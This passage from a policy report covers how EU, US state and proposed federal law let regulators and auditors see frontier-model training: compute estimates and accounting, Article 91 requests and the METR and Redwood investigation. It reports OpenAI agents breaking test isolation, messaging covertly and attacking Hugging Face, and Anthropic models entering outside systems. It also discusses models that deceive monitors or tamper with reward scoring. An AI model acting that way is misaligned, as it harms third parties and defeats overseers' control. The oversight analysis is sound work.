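The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and Mondaq explains the main steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to produce its documentation and any further information needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. A provider that ignores it or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

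The Commission used Article 91 within the month. The first requests must have gone out by 26 August, when Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Commission had used the new powers for the first time that week. A Commission spokesman said the requests went to more than 30 companies, as Borak (2026) reported the same day in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, which may come from Virkkunen's own announcement. She posted about them on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), and the Commission confirmed them to the press on 1 September.

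One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies received the safety requests and about 20 received the copyright and data requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's figure of more than 30 for the copyright set alone is therefore probably the total for both. The Commission did not name the companies at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports.

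The safety questions are more about how developers handle a model than about how it changes during training. Nemko Digital lists protection against theft of the model by people or other AI systems, the access given to outside evaluators, what the developer does with their recommendations, and monitoring after release. Borak reports that the requests also cover how companies train their models, but the other accounts suggest that this refers to the training data. Mondaq says the second set of requests went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content. None of the accounts mentions loss curves, checkpoints or measurements of a model's internal structure.

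The requests also show that the AI Office is willing to press for more than a company chooses to disclose. It sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests followed two incidents in the summer, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The answer will matter for training records too, because both companies were still testing when the attacks happened, and a narrow reading of the Act would leave much of what happens inside a laboratory outside the AI Office's authority.

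### California, New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence, and public bodies gain the means to check it. The law also aims to generate evidence for later policy. Measurements from training would suit that purpose well, but the law doesn't require developers to disclose them.

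California's SB 53 requires four kinds of disclosure from large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses, the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. According to CNA, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

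The quarterly summary is the most relevant of these for training because it covers unreleased models, which developers often use for their own research and coding. This summary of risks could mention that a model changed abruptly late in training, if the developer thought this mattered. The law doesn't specify what evidence must support the summary, so a company could write one without ever having looked at its checkpoints.

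Under SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, even a dramatic event can fall outside mandatory reporting. Loss of control over a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's infrastructure, but nobody appears to have been physically hurt.

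The remaining part of the definition is less clear-cut. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to produce it. The Hugging Face attack started in a test of hacking ability, which is not obviously a test designed to produce deception. One could argue that this clause applied, but a developer could argue that escaping a sandbox is different from deceiving the model's developer. European law has a different threshold, and according to an earlier Euractiv headline, OpenAI notified the EU of the same attack under the AI Act.

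New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, as Ziosi and colleagues note. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law more closely but kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. These audits could give an outsider more access to training records than a published framework does, depending on what the auditor has to check. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own framework has reason to open the training logs only where the framework includes a commitment about training.

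### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report large training runs to the government until January 2025. The most detailed current proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's bill history, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action as of 9 September.

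The bill's duties increase with company size. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of compute. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a very large one, the figures are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

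A company therefore comes under the bill as soon as it starts a large enough run, but it doesn't have to publish a report until it deploys the model. The required contents resemble California's: release date, languages, intended use, restrictions, risk assessments and their results, and how much a third party was involved. The list doesn't include how the developer trained the model. The report's summaries must be machine-readable so that others can verify claims about the model. That format would also suit training curves if a later regulation added them.

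The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. "Loss of control of such model" counts whether or not anyone gets hurt, so a developer would probably have to report an event like the Hugging Face attack. The developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The definition also covers a model that uses deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, if the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. This could happen during reinforcement learning. If a model learned to tamper with the system that scored its answers and hid the tampering, an event in training might itself require a report. Ordinary reward hacking would rarely meet that standard.

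The Commerce Department would receive these reports through a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who could issue regulations requiring them to include more information, such as the loss and reward curves for the days before an incident. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless the two agreed on another schedule.

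Outside reviewers would get much more than the public. Every large developer would hire a third party once a year to audit whether it had followed its framework. Very large developers would also engage an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework and the company's risk monitoring were adequate. Both would have access to the materials, records, personnel and systems they reasonably needed. The developer could impose security rules, such as requiring the annual auditor to read documents on the premises without taking copies. The verification organisation would have to report any material limit on its access.

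The bill's licensing rules offer the best opening for structural measurements. An organisation applying for a licence would submit a plan of its proposed "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" and explain how it would keep them up to date. The plan could include the LLC or the calibrated trait measurements that Nghiem and colleagues tested. If the plan were approved, the organisation would have a good argument that it needed checkpoints to carry it out. But to approve the plan, the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate to ensure that the models under assessment achieved an acceptable level of risk mitigation. A method without a demonstrated link to dangerous capabilities might fail that test if the plan depended heavily on it, so an applicant would do better to propose it alongside behavioural tests.

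The verification organisation would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information or "emergent model capabilities" undermined an earlier conclusion. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings. The developer and the verification organisation would keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years, and the government could see both on request. The supporting materials would arguably include any checkpoint that a verifier had relied on, but the developer could delete checkpoints that nobody had examined.

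The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which could mean stopping a training run. The Secretary would have to put the factual basis in writing and, where the department had published relevant methods, use them to prepare a technical assessment. A sudden and well-understood change in a run could support a finding of imminent risk. But the bill doesn't give the Secretary regular information from inside training, so the warning would have to come from an incident report, a verifier or the developer.

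### Other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader plan, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors circulated that plan in June as a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft's first title deals with the governance of frontier AI.

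CNA described other proposals before Congress in September 2026. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it caused harm. Senators were also considering a duty of care, which would require companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm. One version would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence of those steps. The reporting requirement would come closer to covering training than most existing rules do, because a developer may first see dangerous behaviour in a training checkpoint. Under a duty of care, a developer could use its training records to show that it had monitored the model for problems.

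Until Congress passes such a law, general law fills only part of the gap. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. But CNA notes that a developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data has leaked and no investor or consumer has been harmed.

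| Law | What it requires about training | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53: technical documentation | Training process, design choices, training time and "other relevant details" | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| EU AI Act, Article 53: public summary | Content used for training | The public | By release in the EU |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary; systemic-risk models) | General description of training method and data in the model report | AI Office | Around release, with later updates |
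| California SB 53 | No separate item; risk assessments may draw on training evidence | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | At release; every three months for internal use; within 15 days for incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | The public and the state | From January 2027; within 72 hours for incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Broadly as in California, with an annual audit | The public, the state and auditors | Audits from 2028 |
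| FRONTIER Act (not enacted) | No separate item; reviewers could see training records they reasonably needed | The public, the Commerce Department, auditors and licensed verifiers | At release; every three months for internal use; at least every six months for verifiers' reports; within 72 hours for incidents |

### Could a regulator demand structural measurements?

None of these instruments appears to require a structural measurement or a loss curve from developers. The EU comes closest, by requiring a description of the training process in the technical documentation. A regulator who wanted more would have to rely on general powers, which are strongest in Europe.

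Suppose a developer has already calculated an LLC curve for its own research. The AI Office could request the curve under Article 91 if it could explain why it needed the curve to judge compliance. The Office might argue that the curve was part of the training process the developer had to document, or that the developer had relied on it to assess systemic risk. The second argument would be hard to resist if the developer's safety framework mentioned the measurement. The Office would have a weaker case if the developer had done nothing with the curve after calculating it.

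Requesting a measurement the developer had never made would be more contentious. Article 91 lets the AI Office obtain documents and information, and a company could object that this does not oblige it to do new research. The AI Office could instead evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the regulation governing these evaluations, in force since 10 August 2026. The regulation covers the technical means by which providers give access to a model and the appointment of independent experts. An expert with access to the final weights could estimate the final LLC, but would also need a series of earlier checkpoints to find stage boundaries. It is unsettled whether access to "the model" includes those checkpoints.

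The AI Office would need qualified staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Virkkunen told reporters that evaluating the most advanced models was becoming harder and required a high level of expertise. A small team would probably learn more by requesting ordinary training logs, which it could read immediately, than by commissioning LLC estimates, whose meaning is still disputed.

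The AI Office can also receive information it didn't request. People who work with providers can securely report possible violations through its Whistleblower Tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An engineer who knew that the official description of a training run left out a serious failure could report it, and the Office could then ask for the relevant records by name.

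State regulators in America have far fewer legal means of obtaining this information. The most direct is to hold developers to their own promises, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that promised to monitor a structural measurement and pause at a certain value would have to do so, and an auditor in Illinois could ask to see the results. This may discourage companies from making such promises, since a vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one. The FRONTIER Act would authorise a regulator to set minimum requirements, which would reduce the advantage of being vague.

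Developers limit all of these powers when they delete checkpoints, because nobody can take a new measurement from a deleted checkpoint. Storage costs give them good reason to delete most of them. If a rule required developers to keep a modest number of checkpoints, spaced across the run, regulators would not have to decide now which measurements will matter.

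## How is training compute reported, and can the figure be checked?

Training compute is the only quantity from inside a training run that frontier-model laws already use. It determines which models come under the strictest rules, and in Europe developers must report their estimate and the method behind it. That makes it the best precedent for reporting anything else about a run. Outsiders still find the figure hard to confirm, even though it is a single number with an agreed unit and developers need it for their own planning.

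### Counting from the model and from the hardware

One way to estimate training compute starts from the model. When the model makes its predictions, each weight takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the gradient takes about four more. For a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, this gives

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

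The other way starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. The European Commission (2025) sets out both formulas in its guidelines and lets providers choose between them.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, puts the training data at 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives

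6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta states the same figure as its training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The match is weak evidence that the figure is correct, because Meta probably used the same formula.

The hardware estimate needs three inputs. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with details from Meta's model card, lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, gives its peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Meta reports utilisation of between 38 and 43 per cent, depending on the stage of pretraining. At 41 per cent, the result is

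30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware estimate is about 19 per cent higher than the model estimate, probably for two reasons. First, the chips did no useful work during failures and restarts. Meta says useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time, so if the listed hours include the idle periods, the hardware estimate could fall to about 4.1 × 10^25. Second, the formula behind the model estimate leaves out some of the work done by attention heads, which grows with the length of the text. NVIDIA's count for a sequence of 8,192 tokens is about 9 per cent higher than the formula's, which would raise the model estimate to about 4.1 × 10^25 as well. The close match is partly luck, since the listed hours may also include post-training.

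| Method | Assumption | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Six operations per parameter per token | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Model | NVIDIA's count for each sequence | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 41 per cent utilisation, with 10 per cent of the hours idle | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 41 per cent utilisation throughout | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 50 per cent utilisation throughout | 5.5 × 10^25 |

The last row shows how an outsider's guess can distort the estimate. The Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation in its worked examples, and for Llama that assumption would give an estimate 45 per cent above the one calculated from the model. Choosing the wrong peak speed would cause a larger error. The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so using that speed by mistake would double the total.

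### Thresholds and notification

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. Every estimate of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute lies between these two figures, so the choice of estimation method would not change the model's legal position.

According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or certain other outputs, such as images. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

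A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notification includes the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The duty can begin before training. Because providers allocate computing resources well in advance, the Commission expects them to know when a planned run will pass the threshold, PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. Waiting until training starts would leave little time, since Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days of continuous training at the speed Meta reported for 16,384 chips.

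Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider may use any estimation method it believes is accurate to within 30 per cent, because some estimates are made before the training run. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the actual figure could therefore be above or below the 10^25 threshold. The provider has to document its assumptions and the uncertainty, so an official could at least question them. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement.

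A rough compute figure is good enough if regulators use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use a threshold only to pick out potentially risky models for notification and testing, and that they add other metrics over time. Few other measurements could replace compute for this purpose, because it is known before training begins.

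### Federal reporting in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which was in force for about 15 months, required developers to tell the US government about training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Developers also had to disclose how they managed cybersecurity and other risks (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

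The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting system in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including those planned for the next six months, and on their largest computing clusters. They would also have answered questions about who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected and what their safety tests had found. The cluster reports would have given the government a partial inventory of the hardware capable of such training.

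President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, and the department does not appear to have issued one since. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which already lets the government collect information from industry, so a later administration could probably revive it without asking Congress. The FRONTIER Act would restore a federal compute threshold through new legislation.

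### Where honest counts differ

Two developers can follow the same formula and still disagree about which operations to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two earlier sets of public guidelines, the Commission's draft and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The paper's first principle is to count all the compute a project used. The Commission's rule is narrower. Providers of models with systemic risk should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but they can leave out compute that only helped their staff learn something.

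The Commission draws fine distinctions over synthetic data, which a model writes for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants it to count the compute used to generate all 100. The developer doesn't have to count compute from failed data-generation experiments whose results it throws away, or compute used to make synthetic data that anyone can download. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that this compute should not be tracked at all, because a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training data and so the amount generated has no direct connection to the amount used. That is a fair complaint about record-keeping, but without the rule a developer could do much of the work of improving a model in a stage that the total leaves out.

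Discarded training is harder to classify. The developers learned from the first Apertus 1.5 run but kept none of its weights, so its compute would probably fall outside the Commission's total. The case is less clear when a run returns to an earlier checkpoint after an error, because the abandoned steps are part of the same run but don't contribute to the final weights. A count based on chip-hours would include those steps unless someone subtracted them, but a count based on the tokens used to train the finished model would omit them.

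Reinforcement learning widens the gap, because generating the model's answers takes about two operations per parameter for every token. Suppose the model generates four tokens for each one it trains on. Per parameter, generation takes eight operations and training takes six, so a developer that counted only the training would report 43 per cent of the total. The Commission's list has no separate entry for generating these answers, but its rule on synthetic data suggests that this compute counts, even for answers the developer discards. The list exempts the training of reward models, which score the answers.

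The largest discrepancy comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active for each token. Using the active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, *UberWeb* (2026) arrives at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With all 400 billion parameters, the same formula gives 4.1 × 10^25, about 31 times as much and well over the EU threshold. The lower figure is correct because inactive weights are not used in the calculations. The Commission offers the formula only for dense models, but a reader who knows only a model's advertised size could easily misuse it.

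The Commission also lets providers leave out calculations that training software often repeats to save memory, though a counter on the chip would record the repeats. It also excludes the compute that went into a parent model, a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate. The smaller model can therefore have a modest total even when much of its ability comes from a run that used far more compute. These exclusions are defensible as long as everyone applies them, so the description of what the developer counted is as important to an auditor as the number.

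### What the total leaves out

Even an exact compute figure gives little information about how a model developed. During the run that produced Llama 3.1 405B, Meta increased the share of non-English text and mathematics, added more recent web pages, and cut back on data it later judged to be poor. It raised the batch size twice. Towards the end, it lengthened the training sequences in six stages, then lowered the learning rate to zero and averaged several checkpoints to make the final pretrained model. Meta could have chosen differently at each point and reported the same compute.

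Small amounts of compute can also have large effects. When Meta added GSM8K's training questions to the final phase of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, the model's score on held-out GSM8K questions rose by 24 per cent. The 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. An auditor would need to know what data was used in the final phase to interpret either result, and the compute total does not show this.

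The compute figure is also a poor guide to how a model compares with others over time. *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's database, ranks the model 169th of 248, down from second of 67 when Meta released it. Some of the models above it doubtless used more compute, but a model trained with almost four times the EU's compute threshold is now well down the list. A fixed threshold therefore picks out a group that becomes less exceptional every year.

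### How could an outsider know that no run is missing?

A regulator can check the compute estimate for a declared model against the model's size, the amount of training data and the hardware used. This comparison can't reveal undisclosed models or runs, and neither the EU nor California requires a complete list of runs.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly for treaties between states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide it into two tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared uses of computing power were what the party being checked claimed, and that there were no large undeclared uses. For known data centres, one approach to the second task is compute accounting, in which the verifier measures how much computing a site did and checks that the declared work adds up to nearly all of it.

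The simplest version counts chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The declared work accounts for

chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

A hypothetical data centre runs 10,000 H100 chips continuously for 30 days, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer declares a training run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and its separate records show that 1.5 million chip-hours went to answering users' requests. The number of chip-hours left unaccounted for depends on the utilisation the verifier assumes for the training run.

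| | At 40 per cent utilisation | At 50 per cent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Total chip-hours | 7.2 million | 7.2 million |
| Declared training run | 4.9 million | 3.9 million |
| Answering users | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Unaccounted for | 0.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Training those hours could supply | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

Neither remainder would be enough to train a model above the EU threshold in one month. If the same gap appeared every month, it would add up to 10^25 FLOP in about nine months on the first assumption and in a little over three on the second. A cautious verifier would assume the higher utilisation to stop an unusually efficient developer from building up a hidden surplus. But an honest developer that ran at 40 per cent would then be unable to account for a million chip-hours, even though it had used them as reported.

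Baker and colleagues suggest reducing such false alarms by basing the assumed utilisation on what similar clusters achieve in practice, and by helping developers to reach that level. They say utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and the hardware. Utilisation during training is far more predictable, and often reaches about 50 per cent. Reinforcement learning would be harder to account for, because it mixes training with generating answers and the two tasks use chips differently.

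The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw. That requires knowing how many operations a chip performs per unit of energy, which varies with the type of work, the chip's clock speed and its temperature. Meta noticed that midday heat changed Llama's training speed by 1 to 2 per cent. The verifier could also compare the pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared work. Baker and colleagues consider both methods partly unsolved, in a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed.

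Chip-hours are easier to measure. Electricity meters on each server could record when its chips were active, with cameras and tamper-evident seals to protect the meters. Cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour, so a national regulator could start with invoices and usage logs before installing any equipment, at least for developers that rent their chips. A company that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to supply a second set of records.

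Compute accounting works only if the declared runs are real, so a verifier would also have to check samples of them, for example by replaying short segments. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre could show that it had not carried out a prohibited run. It would keep a registry of what its chips did, a verifier would check the entries, and the unaccounted chip-hours would be too few for such a run. They consider this difficult because replaying declared work requires a computing facility that both sides trust, and most of the other methods they review need years of research before anyone could use them.

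The precision available now would suit a broad threshold better than a strict ban. If accounting can explain 90% of a site's activity, the remaining 10% may not matter when training a dangerous model would take most of the site for months. Baker and colleagues point out that the share that can safely go unexplained shrinks as data centres grow and as developers get the same capability from less compute. Accounting is even more limited for a regulator interested in training dynamics, because it can establish that a run took place but not what happened during it.

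### Hardware outside the known data centres

All of this assumes that the verifier knows where the chips are. Because few companies make chips, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking them from the factory onwards rather than trying to find secret data centres. Inspectors could begin with existing technology by visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. Chips that reported their own location would make this less intrusive but would need better protection against tampering.

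Employees are another source of evidence, and probably the quickest to use. Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might notice that a declaration left out a run they had worked on. Baker and colleagues propose regular staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, but are unsure how well either would work against a determined government that chose its staff for loyalty. Both are more likely to work at a company under ordinary domestic law, which has much less control over what its employees say. The AI Office's Whistleblower Tool already provides a protected channel.

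Rahman's work casts doubt on the more basic assumption that a very large training run needs a very large data centre. He simulated training spread across many sites and found that such a run could in principle exceed the compute thresholds in current laws, though much less efficiently than a run at a single large facility. This finding is a projection from published experiments to larger scales, and the most recent experiment used to calibrate the simulation trained a 72-billion-parameter model. However, Rahman generally chose pessimistic assumptions about efficiency, and the techniques are still improving.

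He recommends that any law regulating models should also require operators to register their computing clusters, with limits based on the AI chips' memory as well as their speed, because memory determines how large a model a site can hold. He would support the register with chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting, which examines financial records for unexplained purchases or activity. The register would also list the sites whose capacity must be accounted for, which is the first thing compute accounting needs.

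## What do third-party auditors get to see of a training run?

For now, third-party auditors see only what a developer agrees to show them, usually a finished or nearly finished model, though Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Finding out what happened during a training run requires examining the developer's own records. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much deeper access, and in November OpenAI agreed to show some of them checkpoints and other records from training.

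### The access auditors ask for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed proposal for outside experts to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against standards. These auditors would need access to training processes, model internals, governance records, interviews with staff, and information about how the company allocates its computing power. Brundage and colleagues don't think public disclosure can replace this access, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Most training records are also legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation.

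The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and auditors need more access at each one:

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
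- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** leave fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

For a training run, the levels would probably differ in how far auditors could check the developer's account. At AAL-1, an auditor might read that account. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare it with logs, checkpoints and what the engineers say. AAL-4 would require proof that the records belong to the run that produced the model and that none are missing.

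Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measurements, so an auditor could propose estimating the LLC even if the developer had never done so. Audit conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, as they might after another round of reinforcement learning (RL). To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand for them.

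### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case of third-party access. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test with agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies the loss of control over AI, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

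The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They started with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and ended with about 1,300. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment for the work, but it used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

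OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The investigators could not query the main model, a research model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran most of the other agents.

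OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators could say whether they thought something important was missing, and they reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report to the company contained more than 100.

Under these terms, the investigators could see the attack well but almost nothing of the training behind it. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose during training, as well as earlier incidents, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. One of the marked redactions removed details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another, but the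 investigators could not pursue this. They also could not examine whether the research model had influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by writing training data for other models.

According to The Decoder, METR had asked for a broader inquiry that would trace misbehaviour to the RL runs that had reinforced it, find out whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need a series of checkpoints or the answers the model wrote during training to determine when the behaviour began.

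Even the records the three investigators did receive were too much for them to read, so they relied on AI agents. The agents produced more than 1,000 pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. An auditor with the full output of a frontier RL run would probably depend on AI even more.

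### The promises of September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works on a developer's premises or in its systems, with continuing access. Anthropic committed in September to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds its models. This clearly covers training, but observing a run is different from having a right to its records. Altman's phrase, "employee-like access", is also imprecise, since an engineer on the training team can presumably see far more than an employee in sales.

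On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A company could apparently comply without giving reviewers access to its training logs.

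Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, the two companies had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued publicly that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

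The companies and evaluators have also disagreed about publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Even those redactions can remove a lot from a report on training, because information about a model's risks often overlaps with what companies regard as trade secrets.

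### What OpenAI agreed to in November

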